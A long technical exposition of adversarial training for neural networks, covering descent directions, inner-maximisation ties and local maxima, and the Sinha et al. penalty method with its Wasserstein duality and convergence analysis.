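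In the thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre Gomez (2023) claims the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. Its correctness depends on which perturbations the attacks find. If they all return the perturbation with gradient a and miss the one with gradient b, DDi takes the same bad step along −a as ordinary training. Including perturbations that are not quite the worst is less dangerous, because the shortest vector v still has a positive inner product with every gradient in the collection. So −v remains a descent direction as long as the true worst perturbations are included. But the extra gradients can make v shorter, or even zero, and stop training at a point that is not stationary.

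Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with standard PGD training, which takes its gradient from a single attack. One test was a synthetic problem small enough to draw as a contour plot. Cevher's slides show 50 iterations of both methods on this problem, where DDi provided better directions than the PGD adversary. The other test trained a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The slides show its robust accuracy over 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. With DDi, robustness increased more steeply early in training, and training was more stable. The abstract of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports the early gain only for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's outputs by their mean and spread over the current batch.

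With ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledged that current theory could not explain why. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows a separate comparison that adds back batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum, which the theory leaves out. Each breaks an assumption behind DDi. ReLUs make the gradient discontinuous. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the others in the batch, so the inner problem no longer splits into one maximum per example. Momentum moves θ along a running average of past gradients, so the step does not follow the descent direction computed at the current point. The experiments therefore support DDi in the setting it was designed for, but give little reason to replace PGD in the networks people usually train. Cevher concedes in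 his slides that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

### Why training can work without the corollary

The corollary can fail only where φ has a kink, and under Danskin's conditions the kinks form a set of measure zero. Adding "at almost every θ" therefore makes it true. Mądry and colleagues included the Lipschitz property needed for this argument in their statement of the theorem, but they used a measure-zero argument only for the points where ReLUs make the loss itself non-differentiable.

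However, training does not choose its later points at random, and some step sizes can lead exactly to a kink. If φ(θ) is the larger of θ²/2 and −θ, a gradient step with α = 1 from any positive θ lands on the kink at zero, while a step with α = 0.9 does not. Initialization can also cause ties. In logistic regression with all weights initially at zero, every perturbation gives the same loss.

Even at a tie, a step that raises the loss need not be a step in the wrong direction overall. If φ is convex, θ⋆ is a minimiser and v is any subgradient at θ, then

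‖θ − αv − θ⋆‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ⋆‖² − 2α(φ(θ) − φ(θ⋆)) + α²‖v‖².

When α is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one and the step brings θ closer to the minimiser, whether or not the loss falls. So subgradient methods can converge even if the loss does not fall at every step. For losses that are only weakly convex, the later convergence proofs track the Moreau envelope instead of the distance to a minimiser.

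The tie between a and b shows how the averaging happens. Let the two losses be a·θ and b·θ. Descent starts at θ = (0, 0) with α = 0.1, and each step uses the gradient of whichever loss is larger.

| Step | Gradient used | θ after the step | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | a | (−0.1, −0.05) | 0.175 |
| 2 | b | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.05 |
| 3 | a | (0, −0.15) | −0.075 |

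The loss jumps at the first step but is below its starting value after the third. Over the three steps, training uses a twice and b once, matching the weights 2/3 and 1/3 that DDi computes. Three DDi steps with the same α, each of length 0.05 along (0, −1), end at the same point. If we stop the loss from falling below −1, so that the problem has a minimum, (0, −2) is one of the minimisers. The first step in the table then raises the loss but shortens the distance to that minimiser from 2 to about 1.95.

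Stochastic training is another reason not to require a descent direction at every step. A step computed from a small batch often raises the loss on the rest of the data, even without an adversary. The usual analysis requires only that the sampled gradient equal the gradient of F on average, and gradients computed at exact worst perturbations meet this requirement wherever F is differentiable.

### Near ties and finite steps

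The measure-zero reply applies to infinitesimal steps, but training takes finite ones. Suppose the perturbation with gradient a is strictly the worst, and the one with gradient b has a loss lower by Δ. Then φ is differentiable and −a is a descent direction. But if the losses are roughly linear over a step of size α, the step raises the loss at the second perturbation by 1.75α. When 1.75α is greater than Δ, that loss exceeds the old maximum, so the worst-case loss rises.

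The step has crossed a ridge of φ in parameter space, where the two losses are equal. With α = 0.1, a step crosses the ridge whenever the two losses are within 0.175 of each other. These points form a band of positive measure around the ridge, so a random point can fall inside it. The band narrows as α shrinks, but at a fixed step size training can keep crossing the ridge, as it does in the table.

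Perturbations with nearly equal losses seem to be common. Cevher shows in the talk that attacks from different starting points end at perturbations well separated from one another, with losses clustered around a value much larger than the loss on the clean input. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Cevher presents it as evidence that the optimised perturbations are typically not unique. It does not establish exact ties, because the losses can still differ slightly and none of these perturbations need be the global maximum.

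Near ties are also harmful only if the gradients with respect to θ conflict. Two perturbations can look very different as images and still exploit the same weakness of the network, so that a single change to the parameters lowers both losses. The objection holds when a·b is clearly negative, because fixing one weakness then makes the other worse. Averaging over the training set weakens the objection further, since one tied example contributes only 1/n of the gradient of F. That is too little to reverse the direction of descent unless the other examples' gradients nearly cancel. But they do nearly cancel close to a stationary point, and many examples may have near ties there at the same time.

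The problem is worst when the model is fully re-optimized against each attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treated adversarial training as a game in which the model and the adversary alternately choose the best response to the other's last move. They proved that this procedure may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, in a statistical model with robust and non-robust features. Yet the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side can improve alone), and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust.

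The loss θδ, with both variables between −1 and 1, illustrates the result. If θ = 1, the adversary picks δ = 1. The model's best response is θ = −1, the adversary then switches to δ = −1, and the model returns to θ = 1. The robust loss stays at its maximum of 1 throughout, while the equilibrium is at θ = 0. The result shows that exact attacks alone do not guarantee convergence, but it does not rule out convergence with small gradient steps, because a best response moves θ much further than a gradient step does.

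### Local maximisers and the restricted set

These arguments all assume that the attack finds a global maximum. For attacks that find only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues applied their corollary to the smaller set S′. They argued that if the perturbation found is a true adversarial example, a gradient step lowers the loss at that example and so makes progress towards a robust model.

The repaired corollary supports the first half of this claim. If the gradient at the perturbation found is not zero, a small enough step in the direction it gives lowers the loss at that perturbation. Whether the step also lowers the robust loss depends on the other perturbations, which S′ leaves out.

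Take the loss g(θ, δ) = θδ + δ², again with δ between −1 and 1. For θ between −2 and 2, both δ = −1 and δ = 1 are local maxima, and the robust loss is F(θ) = 1 + |θ|, which has its minimum of 1 at θ = 0. Suppose the attack always starts at δ = −0.5. For θ below 1, it climbs to δ = −1, where the gradient in θ is −1, so training increases θ. For θ above 1, it climbs to δ = 1, where the gradient is 1, so training decreases θ. As a result, θ hovers around 1, where the robust loss is 2, twice its minimum.

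At every step, the perturbation found is the worst in a suitable S′, and the update lowers the loss at that perturbation, so the argument's conditions are met. But S′ is the interval from −1 to −0.5 when θ is below 1 and the interval from −0.5 to 1 when θ is above 1. Training therefore alternates between descending on two different functions, and the steps on one undo the progress made on the other. When θ is below 1, each step also raises the true robust loss.

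Random starts help in this example. If the starting point is uniform between −1 and 1, the attack ends at the wrong local maximum with probability 1/2 − θ/4 for θ between 0 and 2. The average gradient is then θ/2, which is smaller than the correct value of 1 but has the right sign, so θ drifts towards the minimum. Mądry and colleagues chose a new random start each time an example came up in training, and so saw no benefit in several restarts per batch. The average gradient has the right sign here because more of the starting points lead to the higher peak. If most of them led to the lower peak, the sign would be reversed.

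A suboptimal local maximum can also have a zero gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which stops descent. Liang and colleagues describe such a case and point out that finding an element of the robust loss's subdifferential requires at least one optimal inner solution. Collecting more perturbations, as DDi does, helps only if the search reaches the higher maximum. The alternative is to change the inner problem so that it has only one local maximum, which removes both ties and misleading local maxima.

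## 2017: a penalty that makes the inner problem strongly concave

Ties and misleading local maxima both arise because the loss can have several peaks inside the allowed set. Sinha and colleagues removed the extra peaks by penalizing the adversary for moving an input instead of forbidding moves beyond a fixed radius. If the penalty is large enough, the inner problem has exactly one maximum and gradient ascent finds it quickly. This let them prove that stochastic gradient descent converges, up to an error that depends on how accurately the attack solves the inner problem.

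Write x for the original input and z for the perturbed one. A cost function c(z, x) measures how far the adversary has moved the input. It is zero when z = x, and half the squared Euclidean distance, ½‖z − x‖², is the simplest choice. Changing the label costs an infinite amount, so the adversary never does it. In place of the worst loss within a radius, each example contributes the robust surrogate

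φᵧ(θ; x) = max over z of { ℓ(θ, z, y) − γ·c(z, x) },

where the penalty parameter γ is the price per unit of cost. The new outer objective, Fᵧ(θ), is the average of φᵧ over the training examples.

A large enough penalty fixes the problem with the earlier loss, θδ + δ² with δ between −1 and 1. Its two peaks, at δ = −1 and δ = 1, could leave θ hovering around 1 when the best value was 0. Subtracting the penalty γδ²/2 means the adversary maximises θδ + (1 − γ/2)δ². At γ = 1 there are still two peaks when θ is near zero. At γ = 2 the squared term vanishes and the surrogate is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. At γ = 3 the adversary maximises θδ − δ²/2, which has a single peak at δ = θ for any θ between −1 and 1, so the surrogate is θ²/2. Gradient ascent on δ finds this peak from any starting point, which gives the correct gradient, θ, and training reaches θ = 0.

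### How the price relates to a fixed budget

A duality theorem about probability distributions connects the price to a fixed limit. Picture each of the n training examples as a pile of sand with mass 1/n. The adversary may carry sand elsewhere, and may split a pile, at a cost of c(z, x) per unit of mass moved from x to z. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other. In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, the adversary picks any distribution within distance ρ of the training data. Let R(ρ) be the largest average loss it can cause for a fixed θ. The theorem states that, for every ρ > 0,

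R(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + Fᵧ(θ) }.

One direction has a short proof. Under any plan that costs at most ρ, the average loss equals the average of (loss − γ × cost) plus γ times the plan's total cost. The first term is at most Fᵧ(θ), because φᵧ is the most that any example can contribute, and the second is at most γρ. So R(ρ) ≤ γρ + Fᵧ(θ) for every γ.

The other direction follows from the concavity of R. If the adversary moves half of every pile by one plan and half by another, the transport cost and the loss are each the average of the two plans' values. R is therefore concave in ρ, and at each ρ > 0 some straight line touches its graph from above. Let γ be the slope of that line. Then R(s) − γs is largest, over all budgets s, at s = ρ. An adversary that chooses its own budget and is penalized γ per unit solves the penalty problem for each example separately, so this largest value is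 Fᵧ(θ). Hence R(ρ) − γρ = Fᵧ(θ), and the bound is exact at this γ. This γ is the rate at which the loss the adversary can cause grows with its budget.

In *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) make this argument using the Legendre transform, which describes a concave curve by its tangent lines. Sinha and colleagues had used duality in infinite-dimensional spaces and assumed a continuous, convex cost. Zhang and colleagues' proof is shorter and allows any measurable loss and cost, as long as the adversary can maximise example by example, which is always true for a finite training set. They also show why ρ must be positive. If the loss is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and all the data lie at 0, then R(0) = 0 but R(ρ) = 1 for every ρ > 0, because moving the data an arbitrarily small distance raises the loss to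 1.

A budget for the whole training set gives the adversary more freedom than a radius for each example. Suppose two examples have losses 3δ₁ and δ₂. With a radius of 1 each, the worst average loss is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the average cost of these moves is ½. With a shared budget of ρ = ½, the adversary can move the first example further and the second less, with δ₁ ≈ 1.34 and δ₂ ≈ 0.45, which raises the average loss to √5 ≈ 2.24. The dual formula gives the same value at γ = √5, where γρ and Fᵧ are both about 1.12.

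This extra freedom makes the penalty objective an upper bound on the original one. For a Euclidean radius r, no example costs the adversary more than r²/2, so the robust loss satisfies

F(θ) ≤ R(r²/2) ≤ γr²/2 + Fᵧ(θ).

Training that lowers Fᵧ therefore lowers an upper bound on F. The bound on R is exact when ρ equals the amount by which the adversary actually changes the data under penalty γ. Sinha and colleagues use this bound as a certificate of robustness. They extend it from the training set to the population by adding a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

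Fixing γ is still not the same as fixing ρ. Take the loss 10θz at the single input x = 0, with cost ½z². With a budget ρ the adversary can reach |z| = √(2ρ), so R(ρ) = 10|θ|√(2ρ), which has a kink at θ = 0. At the fixed price γ = 5 it maximises

f(θ, z) = 10θz − 2.5z²,

which peaks at z = 2θ, and the surrogate is 10θ², without a kink. The adversary spends 2θ², an amount that shrinks as θ approaches zero. To keep the budget constant, γ would have to change with θ, and the kink would return.

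### Why a high price leaves one maximum

Three constants describe the smoothness of the loss. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to θ and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input, and leave out the label y, which stays fixed:

- A limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters: ‖∇ℓ(θ, z) − ∇ℓ(θ′, z)‖ ≤ A‖θ − θ′‖.
- B limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input: ‖∇ℓ(θ, z) − ∇ℓ(θ, z′)‖ ≤ B‖z − z′‖. The same constant limits how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters.
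- C limits how fast the input gradient changes with the input: ‖∇ₓℓ(θ, z) − ∇ₓℓ(θ, z′)‖ ≤ C‖z − z′‖.

ReLU networks have no finite C because their gradients jump. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the ELU (exponential linear unit), which replaces the ReLU's corner with an exponential curve.

The constant C caps the upward curvature of the loss:

ℓ(θ, z′) ≤ ℓ(θ, z) + ∇ₓℓ(θ, z)·(z′ − z) + (C/2)‖z′ − z‖².

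The cost ½‖z − x‖² has curvature exactly 1 in every direction:

c(z′, x) = c(z, x) + (z − x)·(z′ − z) + ½‖z′ − z‖².

Now multiply the second line by γ and subtract it from the first. For the penalised loss f(θ, z) = ℓ(θ, z) − γ·c(z, x), this gives

f(θ, z′) ≤ f(θ, z) + ∇ₓf(θ, z)·(z′ − z) − ((γ − C)/2)‖z′ − z‖².

If γ > C, the graph of f falls away from every tangent plane at least as fast as a parabola, which is strong concavity with

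μ = γ − C.

The loss curves upwards by at most C and the penalty curves downwards by γ, so the inner problem is strongly concave when γ > C. The same argument works for any cost whose curvature is at least 1. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, if the cost is the full squared distance ‖z − x‖², the penalty's curvature is 2γ, so γ > C/2 is enough. A large γ also keeps the perturbations small, which limits the robustness that the method can guarantee.

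### The surrogate has a Lipschitz gradient

Strong concavity in z also makes the surrogate smooth in θ, which is Lemma 1 of Sinha and colleagues. There is now only one maximiser, z⋆(θ), so Danskin's theorem gives

∇φᵧ(θ; x) = ∇ℓ(θ, z⋆(θ)).

The penalty does not appear in this gradient because it does not depend on θ. Danskin's theorem requires the maximisation to be over a compact set. Here the inputs may range over the whole space, but strong concavity keeps the maximiser within a bounded region for all nearby θ.

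The next step is to show that the maximiser cannot move too fast. Take two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, with maximisers z₁ and z₂. Because z₂ is the maximiser at θ₂, strong concavity gives

f(θ₂, z₂) − f(θ₂, z₁) ≥ (μ/2)‖z₁ − z₂‖².

The tangent-plane inequality at z₁ gives

f(θ₂, z₂) − f(θ₂, z₁) ≤ ∇ₓf(θ₂, z₁)·(z₂ − z₁) − (μ/2)‖z₁ − z₂‖².

Together these two lines yield

μ‖z₁ − z₂‖² ≤ ∇ₓf(θ₂, z₁)·(z₂ − z₁).

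At θ₁ the point z₁ is the maximum, so no allowed direction leads uphill from it and ∇ₓf(θ₁, z₁)·(z₂ − z₁) ≤ 0. Subtracting this quantity can only increase the right-hand side:

μ‖z₁ − z₂‖² ≤ (∇ₓf(θ₂, z₁) − ∇ₓf(θ₁, z₁))·(z₂ − z₁) ≤ B‖θ₁ − θ₂‖·‖z₁ − z₂‖.

Dividing by μ‖z₁ − z₂‖ shows that the maximiser moves at most B/μ times as far as the parameters:

‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ (B/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

The earlier example, θδ − δ⁴/4, is concave in δ but not strongly concave, because its curvature is zero at δ = 0. Its maximiser is the cube root of θ, whose slope is infinite at θ = 0.

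The gradient of the surrogate changes for two reasons when θ₁ becomes θ₂: the perturbation moves and the parameters move. The first change is at most B‖z₁ − z₂‖ and the second at most A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Adding them gives

‖∇φᵧ(θ₁; x) − ∇φᵧ(θ₂; x)‖ ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, with L = A + B²/μ.

The average Fᵧ has the same smoothness constant. In the example f = 10θz − 2.5z², A is 0, B is 10 and μ is 5. By the lemma, the maximiser moves at most twice as far as θ, and z⋆ = 2θ attains this bound. The lemma also gives L = 100/5 = 20, which is exactly the second derivative of the surrogate 10θ². Neither bound can therefore be improved in general.

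Fᵧ therefore has no kinks, and a gradient step with step size below 2/L lowers it whenever the gradient is nonzero. Fᵧ becomes less smooth as γ falls towards C, because μ shrinks to zero and L grows without limit.

### From inner gap to gradient bias

An attack still stops before it reaches z⋆. In the toy case θδ, a small inner gap could come with a gradient of the wrong sign and full size. Under strong concavity, a small gap forces the perturbation to be close to the maximiser. Let ẑ be the point the attack returns and let η be its inner gap, measured in the penalised loss f. The tangent-plane inequality at z⋆, where no allowed direction leads uphill, gives

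η = f(θ, z⋆) − f(θ, ẑ) ≥ (μ/2)‖ẑ − z⋆‖².

So the attack misses the maximiser by at most √(2η/μ). The parameter gradient changes by at most B per unit of distance in the input, so the gradient bias is at most B√(2η/μ), and

squared gradient bias ≤ 2B²η/μ.

The example attains this bound. Its gap is η = 2.5(ẑ − z⋆)² and its gradient with respect to θ is 10z, so the squared bias is 100(ẑ − z⋆)² = 40η, which equals 2·10²·η/5. If an attack finds a point whose gap is η = 0.01, that point is about 0.063 away from z⋆, so the gradient is off by about 0.63 and the squared bias is 0.4. One line of the proof by Sinha and colleagues gives the bound as B²η/μ, which omits a factor of 2. Their theorem includes this factor, and the example shows that it is necessary.

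The bias depends on the square root of the gap, so halving the bias requires a gap four times smaller. Over a training set, the gradient error is the average of the errors on each example, and the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. The bias of the whole gradient therefore depends on the average gap, and a few examples with large gaps matter only in proportion to their contribution to that average. The errors can also cancel if they point in different directions, but this is not guaranteed.

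### The training algorithm and its convergence

Sinha and colleagues use the usual training loop with a different attack. For each sampled example x, the attack runs gradient ascent on f(θ, z), starting from z = x, until the inner gap is at most η. The descent step on θ then uses ∇ℓ(θ, ẑ), where ẑ is the point where the attack stopped.

With the cost ½‖z − x‖², an ascent step of size β replaces z by z + β(∇ₓℓ(θ, z) − γ(z − x)). The first term moves the input towards higher loss and the second pulls it back towards the original, so the attack needs no projection onto a ball. Because f is strongly concave in z, the gap between f(θ, z) and its maximum over z is at most ‖∇ₓf(θ, z)‖²/(2μ). The attack can therefore stop once the norm of ∇ₓf is at most √(2μη), which guarantees a gap of at most η.

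Let Δ be the difference between Fᵧ at the starting parameters and its infimum, and let T be the number of training steps. Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues states that, with a suitable constant step size, the average of the expected ‖∇Fᵧ(θ)‖² over the training steps is at most

σ√(8LΔ/T) + 2B²η/μ,

where σ² bounds the variance of the sampled gradients. The loss may be nonconvex in θ.

A short proof uses the descent inequality for biased gradients from Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*. Let v be the gradient that the algorithm computes at θ. Its mean is ∇Fᵧ(θ) + b, where b is the gradient bias, and its variance is at most σ². Because Fᵧ is smooth with constant L,

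Fᵧ(θ − αv) ≤ Fᵧ(θ) − α∇Fᵧ(θ)·v + (Lα²/2)‖v‖².

Take the average over the random draw. The mean of v replaces v in the middle term, and the mean of ‖v‖² is at most ‖∇Fᵧ(θ) + b‖² + σ². If α ≤ 1/L, then Lα²/2 ≤ α/2, and

E[Fᵧ(θ − αv)] ≤ Fᵧ(θ) − α∇Fᵧ(θ)·(∇Fᵧ(θ) + b) + (α/2)‖∇Fᵧ(θ) + b‖² + Lα²σ²/2.

When we expand the square, the two products of ∇Fᵧ(θ) and b cancel:

E[Fᵧ(θ − αv)] ≤ Fᵧ(θ) − (α/2)‖∇Fᵧ(θ)‖² + (α/2)‖b‖² + Lα²σ²/2.

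Each step thus lowers the objective in proportion to the squared true gradient, and the bias and the sampling noise can take back some of the progress. Over T steps the objective can fall by at most Δ in total. Summing the inequality and dividing by αT/2 gives

average of E‖∇Fᵧ(θ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + αLσ² + ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² now stands for its upper bound, 2B²η/μ. A larger α shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best compromise is α = √(2Δ/(Lσ²T)), which makes both equal to σ√(2LΔ/T), and their sum is σ√(8LΔ/T). The condition α ≤ 1/L holds once T ≥ 2LΔ/σ².

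This proof takes σ² to be the variance of the gradient that the algorithm computes. Sinha and colleagues define σ² as the variance of the gradient at exact maximisers. With their definition, the inequality in their appendix gives 18 instead of 8, with further factors that approach 1 as α shrinks, but the rate is the same. If no parameter gradient is longer than σ, then σ² bounds both variances.

### The error floor

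More training shrinks the first term of the bound in proportion to 1/√T but does not change the second. At a point where the true gradient equals −b, the computed gradient is zero on average, so the training steps do not move the parameters in any consistent direction.

This happens in the example if the attack always returns a point 0.063 below the maximiser z⋆ = 2θ. The computed gradient is then 20θ − 0.63, which is zero at θ ≈ 0.032. The true gradient there is 0.63, and its square, 0.4, equals the second term of the bound. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a similar case for general smooth functions, so no analysis can remove the floor if all we know about the bias is its maximum size.

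The floor's effect on the final loss depends on the shape of Fᵧ. In the example, the surrogate at θ ≈ 0.032 is only 0.01 above its minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich prove that when the outer objective satisfies the PŁ condition, the bias adds at most ‖b‖² divided by twice the PŁ constant to the final loss. That constant is 20 here, so the bias adds at most 0.4/40 = 0.01. Without such a condition, a bounded bias can make the loss grow without limit. Their example is a function that equals |θ| for |θ| > 1 and is rounded off in between, with a bias of −2 everywhere. For θ > 1 the true slope is 1 but the computed slope is −1, so each descent step increases θ and training diverges. The theorem still holds, because the squared slope of 1 is below the squared bias of 4, but it doesn't rule out divergence.

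The floor is a worst case over all attacks with the same gap, and a particular attack may do better. If the attack in the example starts from the clean input z = 0 and takes k ascent steps of size β < 1/5, its remaining distance to 2θ is (1 − 5β)ᵏ times the initial distance. The bias is then proportional to the true gradient, 20θ, and vanishes with it, so training converges to θ = 0 even with a single ascent step, though more slowly. In the analysis by Ajalloeian and Stich, a bias that is at most a fraction of the true gradient, with the fraction below 1, slows convergence but leaves no floor. Convergence without a floor is less reliable with many training examples. The gradients of single examples usually differ from zero where their average is zero, so the errors of the attacks need not vanish there.

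### How many gradients the inner loop takes

Lowering the floor takes a smaller η, and under strong concavity that is cheap. The argument comes from Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, with the signs reversed for ascent. Let K be the smoothness constant of f as a function of z, so that κ = K/μ. An ascent step of size 1/K raises f by at least ‖∇ₓf‖²/(2K). Strong concavity implies the PŁ condition, so ‖∇ₓf‖² is at least 2μ times the current gap. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/K = 1/κ of the gap, and after k steps

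gap ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵏ · initial gap.

Since 1 − 1/κ is at most e^(−1/κ), the attack needs at most κ·ln(initial gap/η) steps, rounded up, to reach a gap of η. When the attack starts from the clean input, where the penalty has zero gradient, the initial gap is at most ‖∇ₓℓ(θ, x)‖²/(2μ).

The price γ determines how hard this problem is. The loss curves by at most C in either direction, so with the cost ½‖z − x‖² the curvature of f lies between −(γ + C) and −(γ − C), and

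κ ≤ (γ + C)/(γ − C).

The condition number is at most 3 when γ = 2C but can be as high as 101 when γ = 1.02C. With the smaller γ, the attack may take over thirty times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

To lower the floor in the example from 0.4 to 0.01, the gap must shrink by a factor of 40, from 0.01 to 0.00025. That takes at most about κ·ln 40 ≈ 3.7κ extra ascent steps. The example has only one input coordinate, so κ = 1 and a single step of size 1/5 lands exactly on the maximum. A second coordinate makes it harder. For

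f(θ, z) = 10θz₁ − 2.5z₁² − 250z₂²,

the curvatures are 5 and 500, so κ = 100 and the bound allows 369 extra steps. Because this function is quadratic, each step of size 1/500 cuts the remaining distance in z₁ by 1%, and therefore the gap by about 2%, so 184 steps are enough. By comparison, reducing the first term of the theorem by a factor of 40 takes 1,600 times as many training steps.

We can now count the gradients for the whole run. To make the average of ‖∇Fᵧ‖² at most ε², give half of ε² to each term of the theorem. The first term requires

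T = 32σ²LΔ/ε⁴

training steps. The second requires η = με²/(4B²), which takes a number of ascent steps proportional to κ, times a logarithm of κ/ε. If K is also an upper bound for A and B, then L = A + B²/μ is at most (1 + κ)K, so T grows in proportion to κ/ε⁴. The total number of gradients is therefore of order

κ²ε⁻⁴ log(κ/ε).

With enough computation, a point chosen at random from the run has an expected squared gradient norm of at most ε². Halving ε multiplies the computation needed by about 16.

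This count assumes, as is the case in adversarial training, that each sampled input has its own perturbation and that the attack can compute the gradient for that input exactly. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) analyses a more general problem in which all the data share one adversarial variable. The inner ascent then has only noisy gradients, so the algorithm averages them over batches of order κσ²/ε² to control the noise. The total rises to order κ³ε⁻⁴, again with a logarithmic factor, which is κ times the count for separate, noise-free inner problems.

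With exact gradients, Lin and colleagues obtain a bound of κ²ε⁻² gradients, up to a logarithmic factor. In adversarial training, each exact gradient would require a pass over all n examples, so sampling takes less computation once n is larger than about σ²/ε². They also point out a practical problem with nested loops: the right number of inner steps is hard to fix in advance. Methods that take one ascent step for each descent step, such as SGDA, avoid this choice.

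An attack of random length can remove the floor. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) describes earlier work that used gradient estimates of this kind, known as multilevel Monte Carlo, in stochastic gradient descent. For the penalty problem, the attack runs in blocks of κ ascent steps, and a coin toss after each block decides whether to run another. Let gₖ be the parameter gradient after block k. The estimate is g₁ plus 2ᵏ⁻¹(gₖ − gₖ₋₁) for each further block k that runs. Block k runs with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which cancels the weight 2ᵏ⁻¹, so on average the estimate equals the gradient at the exact maximiser. The attack runs two blocks on average. The variance stays finite because the squared bias shrinks by a factor of at least e ≈ 2.7 per block, while the weights only double.

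With b = 0, the descent inequality above has no floor and the logarithm disappears from the count, but σ² is larger. The saving is modest because accurate gradients already took little computation. *Convex Optimization Is Free When Accuracy Is Expensive* (Paing and Jacot, 2026) shows that, for convex outer objectives, the saving from randomisation shrinks to nothing as accuracy requires less computation. If the computation needed to find a gradient to within an error d grows like 1/d, randomisation reduces the total computation needed to reach a loss within ε of the minimum from order ε⁻² to order ε⁻¹·⁵. If it grows like 1/d³, the reduction is from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³.

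## How much robustness strong concavity allows, and what was tried beyond it

The convergence guarantee for the penalty method requires a penalty weight γ above C, the constant that bounds how fast the input gradient changes. A large γ also keeps the adversarial input close to the original, so the guarantee covers only perturbations up to a certain length.

### How far the penalised adversary moves

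With the cost ½‖z − x‖², the gradient of the penalised loss is zero at its maximiser z⋆, which means that

∇ₓℓ(θ, z⋆) = γ(z⋆ − x).

If no input gradient is longer than G, then

‖z⋆ − x‖ ≤ G/γ < G/C.

The ratio G/C is roughly the distance over which the loss stops looking linear. The input gradients at x and z⋆ differ by at most C‖z⋆ − x‖, which is less than γ‖z⋆ − x‖, the length of the gradient at z⋆. Two vectors that differ by less than the length of one of them form an acute angle, so the steepest direction at the clean input still leads uphill at the worst perturbation. Strong concavity therefore holds for attacks whose first gradient step already points roughly the right way.

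In logistic regression both constants have simple formulas. The input gradient has length p‖w‖, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so G = ‖w‖. The curvature along w is p(1 − p)‖w‖², which is largest at p = ½, so C = ‖w‖²/4. The adversary must therefore stay within

G/C = 4/‖w‖.

Doubling the weights makes the model more confident and halves this distance.

Under strong concavity, the adversary also cannot change any correct answer that the model gives with more than 88% confidence. To lower the margin from m to u, the adversary moves the input by (m − u)/‖w‖, and the condition at the maximiser gives m − u = p‖w‖²/γ. On the decision boundary u = 0 and p = ½, so only examples with a margin below ‖w‖²/(2γ) cross it. Strong concavity requires γ > ‖w‖²/4, so this threshold is below 2, and at a margin of 2 the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.88.

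For the earlier weights w = (2, −1) and input (1, 1), with a margin of 1, C = 1.25. At γ = 2.5 the adversary moves the input by 0.447 to (0.6, 1.2), exactly on the decision boundary, so the limit still allows attacks that matter for a linear model.

### Experiments with smooth networks

Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on points in the plane, with one class inside a circle, the other outside, and an empty band between them. About 70% of the points lay inside, so a robust boundary should sit towards the outer edge of the band. The network had hidden layers of four and two units. With ELU units and γ = 2, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data, and the penalty method produced a symmetric boundary, further out than the boundaries from ordinary training or training against a one-step attack. With ReLUs, the penalty method also pushed the boundary outwards but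 left it lopsided.

On MNIST they trained a network with three convolutional layers and ELU units. They set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). For comparison they trained the same network against one-step, iterated one-step and PGD attacks, with the radius set to the typical distance that the penalised adversary had moved. The iterative attacks took 15 steps each. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. The network trained with the penalty method was the most robust to PGD attacks, whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the largest change to a pixel. Training with the penalty took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

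When the penalty on perturbations was halved, which made the adversary stronger, the differences between the methods became less apparent. Sinha and colleagues also compared their method with networks trained against maximum-norm attacks. The methods performed equally well when training allowed only small perturbations. When it allowed large ones, the penalty method was better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in the maximum norm.

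Part of that contrast comes from how they matched the budgets. They set the maximum-norm radius to the average of the largest pixel change the penalised adversary made. A Euclidean adversary concentrates on a few influential pixels, so this radius was relatively large, and the competing methods could change every pixel by that much.

### How strongly deep networks curve

The MNIST experiments also give some evidence about the size of C in a real network. Sinha and colleagues penalized the full squared distance, so the penalty has curvature 2γ. In the network with the larger γ, 2γ was about 0.74 and the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the loss curved upwards by more than 0.74 for about 2% of them. In the network with the smaller γ, 2γ was about 0.37 and strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, so the loss curved upwards by more than 0.37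 for those images.

These figures do not establish a value for C. Sinha and colleagues propose checking the condition approximately by computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training example, but the theorem requires a bound at every input the attack might visit and at all the parameters training passes through.

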